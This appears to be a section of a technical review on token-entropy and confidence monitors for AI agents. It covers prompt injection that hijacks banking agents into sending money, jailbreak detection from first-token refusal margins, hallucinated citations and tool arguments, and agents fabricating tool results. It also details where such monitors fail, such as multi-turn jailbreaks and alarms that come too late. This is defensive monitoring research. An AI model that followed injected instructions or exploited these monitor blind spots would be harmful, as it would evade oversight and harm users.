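The perplexity filter is a weak baseline. It scores the prompt rather than the reply, and its fixed threshold of 25 flagged every harmless Alpaca prompt in the tests on LLaMA-2-13B. A threshold chosen from harmless prompts would have avoided that. In the tests on Qwen2.5-14B, the filter flagged only 31% of harmless Alpaca prompts. GPT-2 did the scoring in both cases, so the scores should not depend on which model receives the prompt. Pang and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from how they formatted the prompts.

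ConfGuard is a fairer comparison because it also uses the model's output. Its rule is close to the first stage of DualSentinel, but it requires eleven tokens with probability above 99% instead of ten. Much of DualSentinel's advantage therefore comes from the second run. Without that run, DualSentinel's false positive rate was above 14% in both set-ups that Pang and colleagues tested. Adding it cut the rate by at least half.

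The two detectors differ most on short strings. When the dictated text was a phrase of a few words, ConfGuard caught 0.05% of attacks, because the phrase ended before the count reached eleven. DualSentinel's rule for replies that end early let it catch 92%, with a false positive rate of 4.4%.

### The harmless text changes the false positive rate

In their own tests of ConfGuard, Wang and colleagues measured average false positive rates of 1.4% to 18.6% across three models and three datasets. Pang and colleagues used the same thresholds and got much higher averages, from 16% to 33%. The two groups tested different models, but differences in the harmless replies probably explain more of the gap. Two of the three datasets in the ConfGuard tests consist of multiple-choice questions, which the models learned to answer with a short sentence naming an option. Many of these answers may be too short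 to contain eleven near-certain tokens. The third dataset contains ordinary conversations, but the tests cut every reply off at 50 tokens, which also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

The dictated strings may also have made detection easier. Wang and colleagues note that a backdoor's target appears very often in training. If 10% of 10,000 examples contain it and training goes through the data three times, the target appears 3,000 times and each clean example three times, which would explain why the model then produces the target with near certainty. In the tests in the table above, the dictated text was a stock refusal of the kind chat models write anyway. An attacker's account number or an unusual command would be less familiar, although a model that copies it from the prompt could still give each token a probability close to 1.

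### Hijacked banking agents had higher entropy

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* studied tool-using agents on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection in which an agent can read transactions and send money. The researchers combined 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four wordings of the injection into 576 scenarios, and ran them all on nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a defence, the attacks hijacked between 82% and 100% of runs, depending on the model.

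For hijacked runs, mean entropy ranged from 0.034 nats per token for Gemma-3-12B to 0.373 for LLaMA-3-8B. Mean surprisal, the negative of mean log-probability, ranged from 0.047 nats for Qwen3-14B to 0.208 for LLaMA-3-8B. Only plots for three models compare hijacked runs with aligned runs, in which the agent kept to the user's task. In those plots, both kinds of run began with similar values, but the hijacked runs drifted towards higher entropy and surprisal, varied more and took more turns to finish.

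The study reports only average differences in entropy and log-probability and did not compute a detection rate from either, so an operator cannot tell how many hijacked runs an entropy threshold would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag. The high detection rates it reports come from a separate detector that uses the model's internal activations. An entropy threshold also cannot be shared across models, because a typical hijacked run by Gemma has less than a tenth of the entropy of one by LLaMA-3.

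Timing is also a problem. In 89% to 100% of hijacked runs, the agent called the attacker's tool in its first action after reading the injection. If the entropy gap appears only in later turns, an alarm would often come after the money was gone, though it could still help an investigator find the run.

Some of the gap may reflect which runs the plots compare. Three models fell for every attack, so their aligned runs include no resisted injections and presumably had no injection. Hijacked runs were also longer, so the data for late turns come from many hijacked runs but only the longest aligned ones. Those aligned runs may come from harder tasks with a different normal level of entropy.

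The study attributes the extra entropy to hesitation between the user's request and the injected one, which is possible but has limited support from the other measurements. The reasoning text rarely contained doubts about the injection, and only 4% to 9% of hijacked runs included explicit resistance. Some models also obeyed the injection almost every time. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives the malicious action a probability of 60% would take it only 60% of the time, so these models' extra entropy must come mainly from other choices, such as the wording of the reasoning, unless the researchers sampled at a low temperature.

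Another measurement suggests that a tool call's arguments matter more than the choice of tool. For Gemma-3-12B, all hijacked runs called the attacker's tool immediately, yet only 11% departed from the first action expected in a harmless run. In most cases, therefore, the malicious action apparently used the same tool as the expected one, perhaps to send money to a different account. Alternatively, the study may have counted some legitimate calls as hijacks, which would blur the comparison between the two groups.

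The entropy and log-probability figures may not cover the same tokens. For Gemma-3-12B, mean surprisal was 0.063 nats, almost twice the mean entropy of 0.034, although the two should roughly match at a temperature of 1. The paper's main text describes both measures as averages over the generated content, while the appendix limits log-probability to the malicious action. Anyone repeating the measurement would first need to establish which tokens each figure covers.

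### Why both findings can be true

An order to take an action leaves a model more freedom than an order to output an exact string. A model that has to output a given link has only one acceptable next token at each step. An agent that has to send money to an attacker still chooses how to explain the payment, what amount to enter and what to do about the user's original request. Copied tokens may therefore make up only part of the tool call.

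Consider an invented payment call of 30 tokens. In harmless runs, such calls average 0.05 nats per token, because most of the text is fixed syntax. In the hijacked run, the first ten tokens average 0.4 nats while the model settles the amount and the description. The next 20 tokens copy the attacker's account number at 0.002 nats each. The mean for the whole call is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.4 + 20 \times 0.002}{30} \approx 0.135 \text{ nats},$$

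nearly three times the normal level. The account number, however, would satisfy DualSentinel's conditions for low entropy. Both effects would occur in one tool call, and which one an operator saw would depend on whether the detector averaged the call or looked for its most predictable stretch.

One of DualSentinel's tests supports this account. The injected instruction in that test was to append a link to the model's normal answer. Entropy stayed high and uneven during the answer, then dropped when the link began. Averaging entropy over the whole reply could have hidden the drop.

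The same hijacked text could look unusually certain or unusually uncertain, depending on the harmless text it is compared with. Pang and colleagues compared attacks with free-form answers and summaries, in which many tokens have several good alternatives. If such text averages 0.5 nats, the payment call at 0.135 looks unusually certain, but it looks unusually uncertain compared with other payment calls at 0.05. The banking study made the second kind of comparison, with other agent runs.

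Run length explains less, because length alone would not make a model uncertain about a string it is copying. A long run does give entropy more time to drift, which fits the widening gap in the banking study. Hijacked runs were also longer, so the gap may have widened partly because of which runs were still going at later steps.

The types of text and the choice of baseline are therefore the most plausible explanations, but neither study tested them directly. A decisive experiment would record entropy token by token in hijacked tool calls, separate copied arguments from the rest, and compare each part with the same part of harmless calls.

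### The first tokens of a jailbroken reply

With jailbreaks, it also matters whether the model complied or refused, and the first words of its reply often show which. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) used the probability that a reply starts with a refusal token, such as "Sorry", to flag toxic prompts.

Entropy is poorly suited to this task because it ignores which token is likely. A model that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and so does a model with the two probabilities swapped, even though the first will probably refuse and the second will probably comply.

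Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore compare two lists of words. One contains signs of refusal, such as "I cannot" and "illegal", and the other signs of compliance, such as "Certainly" and "Step 1". At each position, they average the model's raw scores for the ten highest-scoring tokens from each list and subtract the refusal average from the compliance average. Turning raw scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every score, so the difference is also

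$$S_t = \bar{s}_t(\text{refusal}) - \bar{s}_t(\text{compliance}),$$

where $\bar{s}_t$ is the mean surprisal those ten tokens would have if they appeared next. If the refusal tokens average 9 nats and the compliance tokens 6, the margin is 3 in favour of compliance.

The test covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of jailbreak, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. A language model trained to classify unsafe text labeled 285 of the 720 attempts successful. The mean margin over the first five tokens separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77, and the time at which refusal first overtook compliance did so with an AUROC of 0.78. Searching for refusal keywords reached 0.75, so most of the signal was available from the text alone.

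The pooled figure averages over large differences between combinations. The table gives the AUROC of the five-token margin for each one, with the number of successful attempts in brackets. DeepInception wraps the request in a fictional template, and the multi-turn attack sends three messages that make the topic seem normal before asking for the harmful content.

| Model | DeepInception | GCG suffix | Multi-turn |
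|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 (33) | 0.96 (5) | 0.92 (3) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 (48) | 0.83 (34) | 0.71 (3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 (35) | 0.55 (46) | 0.52 (24) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 (23) | 0.69 (20) | 0.70 (11) |

The best two results are based on only five and three successes. All the results are somewhat optimistic, because for each combination Park and colleagues chose whichever direction separated the outcomes better. A deployed detector would have to fix the direction in advance.

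Park and colleagues checked entropy for only two combinations of model and attack. Successful attacks differed from all harmful attempts by 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen with GCG suffixes and by 0.10 to 0.42 for Llama with the multi-turn attack. If both groups followed bell curves with equal spread, these differences would correspond to AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.62. The comparison understates the gap between success and refusal because the group of all attempts includes the successes. Still, these results are no reason to prefer entropy to a direct comparison of refusal and compliance.

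A simple rule based on the margin is to stop a reply and substitute a standard refusal if refusal has not overtaken compliance within the first five tokens. In the test, this cut the attacks' overall success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. It had no effect on the multi-turn attack for any of the four models, which is a concern for agents because their tasks normally run over many turns.

The rule stopped none of the plain harmless requests, which is surprising because a model that answers a harmless question has no obvious reason to favour refusal either. It did stop 46% of harmless requests that used the same format as a jailbreak. Adding a condition on the margin before the first token lowered that to 12.6%. The method also needs the model's scores for particular words, so the 20 most likely candidates that some commercial interfaces return are not enough.

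A monitor could read the opening of a reply correctly and still misjudge whether the reply is harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives an example of a reply that begins with a refusal and then supplies the harmful content. It also shows replies that contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful. An agent's first tokens may be even less informative, because many harnesses make the model begin with reasoning or the fixed syntax of a tool call.

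### First-token confidence can also point either way

The probability of the most likely first token is simpler to obtain. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, used it to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, whether or not the jailbreak succeeded. They expected jailbreaks to lower this probability because the prompt's instruction to comply conflicts with the model's safety training.

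On AutoDAN attacks, low confidence was a good sign of a jailbreak for Llama-2-7B, with an AUROC of 0.89. The same rule gave an AUROC of only 0.17 for Vicuna-7B and 0.05 for Vicuna-13B, because high confidence indicated a jailbreak in those models. Reversing the rule would give AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95. One likely reason is that AutoDAN searches for prompts that make a particular harmful opening probable, so when the search works well, the first token is predictable, like the start of a dictated string.

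Chen and colleagues restored the expected direction by putting a short instruction before the user's prompt, such as a statement that the model is a good assistant. This raised confidence on harmless prompts more than on jailbreaks. The AUROC rose to 0.80 for Vicuna-7B and 0.94 for Vicuna-13B, but for Guanaco-13B it fell from 0.77 to 0.75. One sentence in the prompt can change whether higher or lower confidence indicates an attack, so an operator who edits a system prompt has to repeat the test.

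### Building a detector without knowing the direction

If an operator does not know whether an attack will raise or lower entropy, the detector has to check for both. A single average can miss an attack because a rise in one part of a tool call can cancel a fall in another. A safer method is to record the highest and lowest mean entropy of any stretch of, say, ten tokens in each run. Each stretch needs a baseline from the same kind of text.

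As with a two-sided running sum, both thresholds have to be stricter to offset the extra false alarms. If each threshold flags at most 0.5% of harmless runs, together they flag at most 1%, regardless of how the two scores depend on each other.

With labelled attacks, a classifier can learn the direction instead. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for failed refusals. It adds up each vocabulary item's probability over the first few positions of a reply and learns from examples which totals go with harmful compliance. Such a classifier can treat high confidence in one token as a warning sign and high confidence in another as reassurance. But it learns patterns specific to the attacks and model in its training data, and the Vicuna results show how badly a learned direction could fail on a different model. The two-sided rule is a sensible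 fallback for attacks the examples don't cover.

The two kinds of alarm also call for different follow-up. After a low-entropy alarm, the harness can search the transcript for the string the agent has just written. If the string appears in the user's request, the agent may be doing its job. If it appears only in a web page or an email, and the agent is about to use it as a payment address or run it as a command, the alarm is worth investigating further. DualSentinel's second run could then test whether the agent writes the string again when the task is altered. A high-entropy alarm has no copied string to trace, so a reviewer or a text monitor has to compare the agent's action with what the user asked for.

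## Flagging the start of a hallucination

An agent can hallucinate without reading anything unusual first, so the best available clue in the token probabilities is the model's uncertainty when it starts to invent something. If training rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, a model will often write a name or a number even when the probability is spread over many candidates.

### An invented citation, token by token

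Suppose a user asks the travel agent for research on jet lag, and the model has no particular study to draw on. It cites "Lindqvist and colleagues (2014)", which does not exist. The probabilities in the table are invented for this example.

| Token | Probabilities from the model | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | 20 beginnings of surnames, 0.05 each | 2.996 | 2.996 |
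| qvist | qvist 0.8, berg 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| and | and 0.95, opening bracket 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| colleagues | colleagues 0.99, one other 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| ( | opening bracket 0.99, one other 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 2014 | 10 years, 0.1 each | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| ) | closing bracket 0.99, one other 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.056 |

At the first token, many surnames are about equally plausible, so entropy is high. Once "Lind" is in the text, few continuations fit a citation, so entropy falls close to zero even though the name is false. Entropy rises again at the year because that is a separate guess.

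Averaging entropy over the whole reply would hide this pattern. If the other 193 tokens of a 200-token reply average 0.5 nats, the citation raises the mean only from 0.50 to 0.51.

High entropy at the surname doesn't prove that the citation is invented. A model that could correctly cite twenty real studies of jet lag would also spread its probability over twenty names. An invented citation can also show little uncertainty anywhere, for example if the model strongly associates Lindqvist with sleep research and gives "Lind" a probability of 0.9.

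### The first invented token is the easiest to detect

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested this pattern on RAGTruth, a dataset of language models' answers, summaries and descriptions based on source material. Its labels mark every stretch of text that contradicts the source or has no support in it. They recomputed the token probabilities for the replies of four open models, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model's replies contained 1,395 to 1,953 hallucinated stretches, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

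Entropy and perplexity separated the first token of a hallucinated stretch from ordinary tokens with an AUROC near 0.8 in all four models. For single tokens, perplexity gives the same ranking as surprisal. For later tokens in the stretch, no measure had an AUROC much above 0.5. The first-token result also varied widely between replies, so a detector that works well on average can fail on a particular reply.

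The comparison may overstate how well entropy detects hallucinations. Ordinary tokens include many predictable ones, such as "of" and the second halves of words, while a hallucinated stretch often begins with a name or a number. The start of a correct name can have high entropy too, so a stricter test would compare invented names with real ones.

Labelling can create the opposite error. Obeso and colleagues point out that only the last digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong. If the label covers the whole phrase, its first token is "born", which may be easy to predict.

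### Comparing invented names with real ones

In a stricter test, Obeso and colleagues asked models for long answers full of names, dates and citations, and had Claude Sonnet 4 check each one with web search. They compared several detectors, including entropy, perplexity, semantic entropy and two activation probes. Each detector scored a name, date or citation by its highest-scoring token.

Semantic entropy is meant to ignore uncertainty about wording. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the standard procedure:

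1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. A second model decides whether each answer implies the other.
3. Compute entropy over the groups.

Suppose six of ten answers give a flight's departure time as nine, three give ten and one gives noon. Semantic entropy is then 0.90 nats, whether the answers use "leaves" or "departs". If all ten gave the same time in different words, it would be zero. Generating the extra samples takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one answer.

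The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The adapters in the last column are small sets of extra weights that the researchers trained together with the probe.

| Test | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
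| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, with thresholds set to flag 10% of real entities, each token measure flagged 30% of the invented ones, semantic entropy 39%, the linear probe 65% and adapters 72%. Semantic entropy therefore improved little on token entropy for long answers, despite needing much more compute.

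The gap was smaller for short answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored higher than the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92. A trivia answer usually contains a single name, so uncertainty about that name is likely to be uncertainty about the fact itself. In a long answer, the model may also be uncertain about which of several true details to mention.

Obeso and colleagues trained the probes on about 25,000 labelled replies, a large advantage over entropy and perplexity, which needed no training. The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the correct entities.

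The test favored entropy in one respect, because on the long answers it scored only names, dates and similar details. High entropy at a word such as "however" therefore could not count as a false alarm. An operator watching a live transcript would have to find these details first or accept many more false alarms.

Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid semantic entropy's repeated sampling by training a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training needs no labels for correct and incorrect answers, and the probe can run before the model writes its first token. On new tasks, it detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness, but it did not match the full sampling method.

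### How late the alarm comes

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks tokens, but not how much invented text appears before an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured this delay on 2,700 RAGTruth replies, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, including log-probabilities, overlap with the source document and whether the source supported the sentence.

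Itkin set each threshold to give an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens of correct text. The table shows results for three of the detectors. The recurrent network processes the measurements in order and carries information forward from earlier tokens.

| Detector | Hallucinated replies caught | Mean delay when caught (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 31% | 30.8 |
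| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 40% | 17.9 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 |

The hallucinated stretches average about 11 tokens, so even the fastest detector typically flags a stretch around the time it ends. This detector also misses three quarters of the hallucinated replies.

The false alarm rate is already too high for most uses. Replies average about 120 tokens, so if alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per token would mean at least one false alarm in about 70% of harmless replies.

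CUSUM helped less here than it did with fluent adversarial suffixes. The recurrent network with CUSUM beat the linear classifier by 19 tokens, but about 13 of those came from scoring each token better and only 4.5 from adding up the scores. This fits Snel and Oh's finding. A suffix can raise entropy at many positions, whereas an invented name may raise it at only one or two, which leaves CUSUM little to add up.

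Surprisal may also add little when the source document is available. In a companion paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026), a network that used only features of the text, such as overlap with the source, reached an AUROC of 0.832 on individual tokens. Adding both surprisal and a check for contradictions raised it to 0.845. The surprisal came from TinyLlama, a separate model with 1.1 billion parameters, so it did not measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the reply.

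### Reading the probabilities as a time series

Another approach is to train a model to recognize replies that contain a hallucination from the whole series. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses the log-probabilities of the chosen token and its leading alternatives, 20 values per position, plus five derived measures, such as the chosen token's rank and the entropy among its alternatives. A recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes the series and gives the reply one score, based on the 15% of positions where the network's internal response is strongest.

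The training data were about 60,000 labelled replies from chat, summarization, question answering and data description tasks. The test added six other kinds of task, including mathematics and code. The reported score is the average of the F1 for hallucinated replies and the F1 for correct ones.

HALT scored 0.670, while the best classifier trained on summary statistics of each reply scored 0.430. That gap overstates the benefit of the time series, because the summary classifier did worse than random guessing in proportion to the two classes, which would score 0.507. Using one threshold for all ten kinds of task may have hurt the summary classifier, since the share of hallucinated replies ranged from about 30% to 95% across them. In another comparison in the paper, a single summary statistic reached 0.480.

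HALT's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for predicting from reply length alone. On the RAGTruth part of the data, HALT scored 0.71 and mean entropy scored 0.37, so hallucinated replies tended to have lower average entropy than correct ones. Averaging can evidently lose the signal that Snel and Oh found at the first token, although the two studies used different models to compute the probabilities.

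The best version of HALT cannot run while the agent is writing, because it reads the finished reply forwards and backwards. A version that reads only forwards scored 0.600. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that signs of a hallucination are often recognizable only in retrospect. An operator could still run the best version before the harness carries out a tool call or shows the reply to the user.

The researchers also varied K, the number of log-probabilities per position. The last column shows the share of total probability covered by the top K tokens, as a range across 12 models.

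| K | F1 | Probability covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 0.635 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 0.658 | 93–99% |
| 15 | 0.661 | 94–99% |
| 20 | 0.670 | 95–99.7% |

More than half of the improvement over K = 1 comes from the first four alternatives. An operator could still use a weaker version of the method if the provider returns only the chosen token's log-probability, but can't use it at all if the provider returns none, as with OpenAI's strongest models.

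In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B scored replies that other sources had written. HALT was therefore detecting text that fit Llama's predictions poorly, not Llama's uncertainty about its own answers. When Llama wrote the replies itself, AUROC varied widely by task. It was 0.90 on SQuAD (questions about a given passage), 0.65 on CoQA (conversational questions) and 0.59 on summaries of news articles.

A trained detector also works poorly with another model's probabilities. HALT's F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, close to the 0.507 for random guessing, when the researchers moved it from Llama to Qwen 2.5 7B. Training a new detector takes only minutes on one graphics processor, but the operator needs labelled replies.

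### When the model is confidently wrong

Entropy can't reveal an error to which the model assigns a high probability. If the training data repeated a false date often enough, the model may give that date a probability of 0.99, as it would a true one. Sampling ten answers would not help either, because all ten would probably contain the same date, and semantic entropy would then be zero.

Models can also be confidently wrong about things they know. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as after a child's request for help with a school project. The model now got some of them wrong. The paper measured certainty by the probability of the first token, that token's lead over the second most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, even the threshold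 that best separated wrong answers from correct ones classed 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as certain.

These errors were not just random noise. Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA in two different settings had an overlap of 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. (The overlap is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either.)

Instruction tuning made wrong answers with a high first-token probability more common. About 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Agents normally run on instruction-tuned models, so a threshold chosen on a base model could miss many of an agent's errors.

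The study used only questions that the model could answer correctly, so it excludes false beliefs in the strict sense. The 10% to 40% range therefore does not measure how common confident errors are among all hallucinations.

### Invented arguments in tool calls

An agent can hallucinate before it writes its final answer. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented premises in the agent's plan, invented tool names or arguments, and misreadings of what a tool returned. In an example of a misreading from *ToolHACE* (2026), the tool returned "Gonzaga" and the agent answered "Miami".

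Uncertainty is harder to see in tool calls than in prose. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters on a public benchmark of tool calls. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered general questions. In one wrong call, a model added an incorrect argument, `year=1882`. Nearly every token in the call had a probability close to 1, and the probability dropped only slightly at a few positions, including the word "year".

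Ye and colleagues pooled all the tasks that the available tools could solve and found that the sum of the token surprisals separated wrong calls from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.76. The highest token surprisal and semantic entropy each reached 0.72, and the mean surprisal reached 0.71. The mean probably does worse because fixed syntax dilutes it. Semantic entropy gained little from its extra samples because most of them contained the same call.

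On tasks that required several calls and a choice of tools, using these scores to refuse the 30% of requests with the most uncertain calls raised accuracy among the requests that were run from 79% to 86%. The scores came from a version of the sum that leaves out tokens required by the syntax.

The results were worse when the user had left out necessary information. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) simulated users who revealed their requests gradually, for example by asking for a flight to Sydney without giving a date. The agent should ask for the date, but it may fill one in. The study counts any value that the user neither stated nor implied as a hallucination, even if the value is correct. The table shows how well four detectors recognized calls by Qwen3-4B that contained such values.

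| Detector | AUROC, similar tasks | AUROC, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Trained text monitor | 0.92 | 0.88 |

On new kinds of task, both entropy measures did no better than guessing. A probe for semantic entropy, like the one Kossen and colleagues proposed, also did no better, with an AUROC of 0.50. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that the model often assigned probabilities above 80% to values it invented. Many missing details have an obvious default. For example, if a user doesn't say how many people are travelling, "1" is a likely guess.

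The text monitor's task was easier in one way, because it could check whether the user had ever mentioned the value. But it was not reliable for every model. On calls by a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, its AUROC fell from 0.90 on similar tasks to 0.63 on new ones. Its scores also come from a slightly different set of calls, which included cases where the agent chose the wrong tool.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect wrong calls to calculator-style tools. Checking whether three samples of the same call agreed was about 94% accurate for each of three models, compared with 73% to 86% for a classifier that read the model's activations. For Qwen-7B, though, the agreement check caught only 45% of the wrong calls. The study did not test surprisal or entropy.

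### Errors the harness can check directly

Some agents invent the result of a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong runs by 13 models and found such fabrication in 0% to 42.5% of each model's wrong runs. The harness was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which a commercial model was used and no tool ran, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. A harness can catch this without token probabilities by checking whether a tool result came before the answer.

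Coding agents also refer to files and functions that don't exist. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found at least one call that did this, or otherwise didn't fit the agent's environment, in 43.9% of 4,398 coding runs. Most of the runs studied had failed, so the share may be lower in ordinary use. More than 85% of the invalid calls involved files, folders or Python names, which software can look up.

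The StateMirror detector does this before the harness carries out a call. On 2,508 actions from failed runs, it had a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.82, which implies it caught about 72% of the invalid calls. It took 1.5 milliseconds per check, while the best text monitor took almost 18 seconds and had an F1 of about 0.60.

A lookup can't catch a wrong value in a valid format, such as a travel date the user never gave. The harness could flag any date that doesn't appear in the transcript, but a simple search would also flag a correct date that the agent had worked out from "next Friday". Entropy at the date's first token could help decide which flagged dates to send to a text monitor, as long as the operator doesn't treat low entropy as evidence that a date is right.

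## Flagging failing or unusual runs as a whole

A run can go wrong even if no single passage looks unusual. An agent may repeat similar searches until it runs out of steps, or hand back an unfinished task with a polite message. To flag such a run, an operator has to combine thousands of token-level surprisal or entropy values into one score.

### From tokens to steps to one score

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, do this in two stages, using a framework from Oh and colleagues. The tokens the agent writes in step $t$ give a step value $u_t$, such as their mean entropy. A rule $A$ then turns the step values into a score for the run:

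$$R = A(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_T).$$

The first stage affects the result. Suppose one step has 900 tokens of reasoning that average 0.3 nats of entropy, and the next is a 30-token tool call that averages 1.5 nats. The mean over all tokens is 0.34 nats, so the tool call has little effect on it, while the mean of the two step averages is 0.9 nats.

The choice of rule can reverse which of two runs looks worse, as in this invented example with five steps per run:

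| | Run A | Run B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step values (nats) | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 1.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 1.40 | B |
| Last step | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |
| Mean of the worst three | 0.87 | 0.70 | A |

In run A, the travel agent is moderately uncertain for three steps while it compares fares. In run B, it is uncertain only once, about which of Rome's two airports the user wants.

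The maximum tends to rise with the number of steps, since a longer run has more chances to reach a high value. Length affects sequence probability even more directly. Sequence probability is the product of all the token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is the total surprisal, a sum over every token.

### A strong signal only at the last step

Li and colleagues tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The agents could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. They answered 646 questions from three deep-research benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried every question eight times, for about 25,800 runs.

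The model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call. The researchers compared these ratings with four token statistics: entropy, perplexity, and the highest surprisal and highest entropy of any token in a step. For runs with at least 11 steps, they measured how well each signal predicted failure at every tenth of the run, and averaged the AUROCs over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

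Halfway through a run, no signal averaged above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Stated confidence then rose to 0.85 at the last step. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

Token statistics were less reliable than stated confidence even for finished runs. The table shows AUROCs on BrowseComp for two of the models.

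| Score for the whole run | Qwen3.5-122B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the step entropies | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Highest step entropy | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Last-step entropy | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Highest entropy of any token | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Last stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.91 |

For DeepSeek, failed runs tended to have a lower mean entropy than successful ones but a higher maximum, so ranking by mean and ranking by maximum would put many of the same runs in opposite order. Across all 15 combinations, last-step entropy averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. The maximum token entropy in a run was steadier, averaging 0.70 and never falling below 0.61, though some of that may reflect run length.

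If an operator flags every run whose stated confidence is below 90 at the halfway point, this catches 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs fail, barely more than the 62% of all runs that do. Applied at the last step, the same threshold catches 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs are failures. These last-step figures imply that it also flags about 17% of successful runs. If only 5% of runs failed, as might happen on easier tasks, then at the same rates about four in five flagged runs would be successful.

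Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on stated confidence. One makes the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence drops during a run. The other lets the run finish and restarts it if the final confidence is below 90, telling the agent that its earlier answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy on all three benchmarks for both models tested. Restarting suits research, where a failed attempt does no damage, but it would not undo a payment the agent had already sent.

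### Why early uncertainty may not last

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later abandons, whether high or low, has little bearing on the final answer. They searched the transcripts for phrases such as "try a different approach" and found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The average BrowseComp run had 8.5 switches.

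The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last switch and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This pattern also held among questions of similar difficulty, which makes it less likely that it arises only because hard questions cause more switching and make early confidence less informative. For GLM-4.7 on the hardest BrowseComp questions, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it.

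This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has read more, so they would probably be more informative even if switching had no effect.

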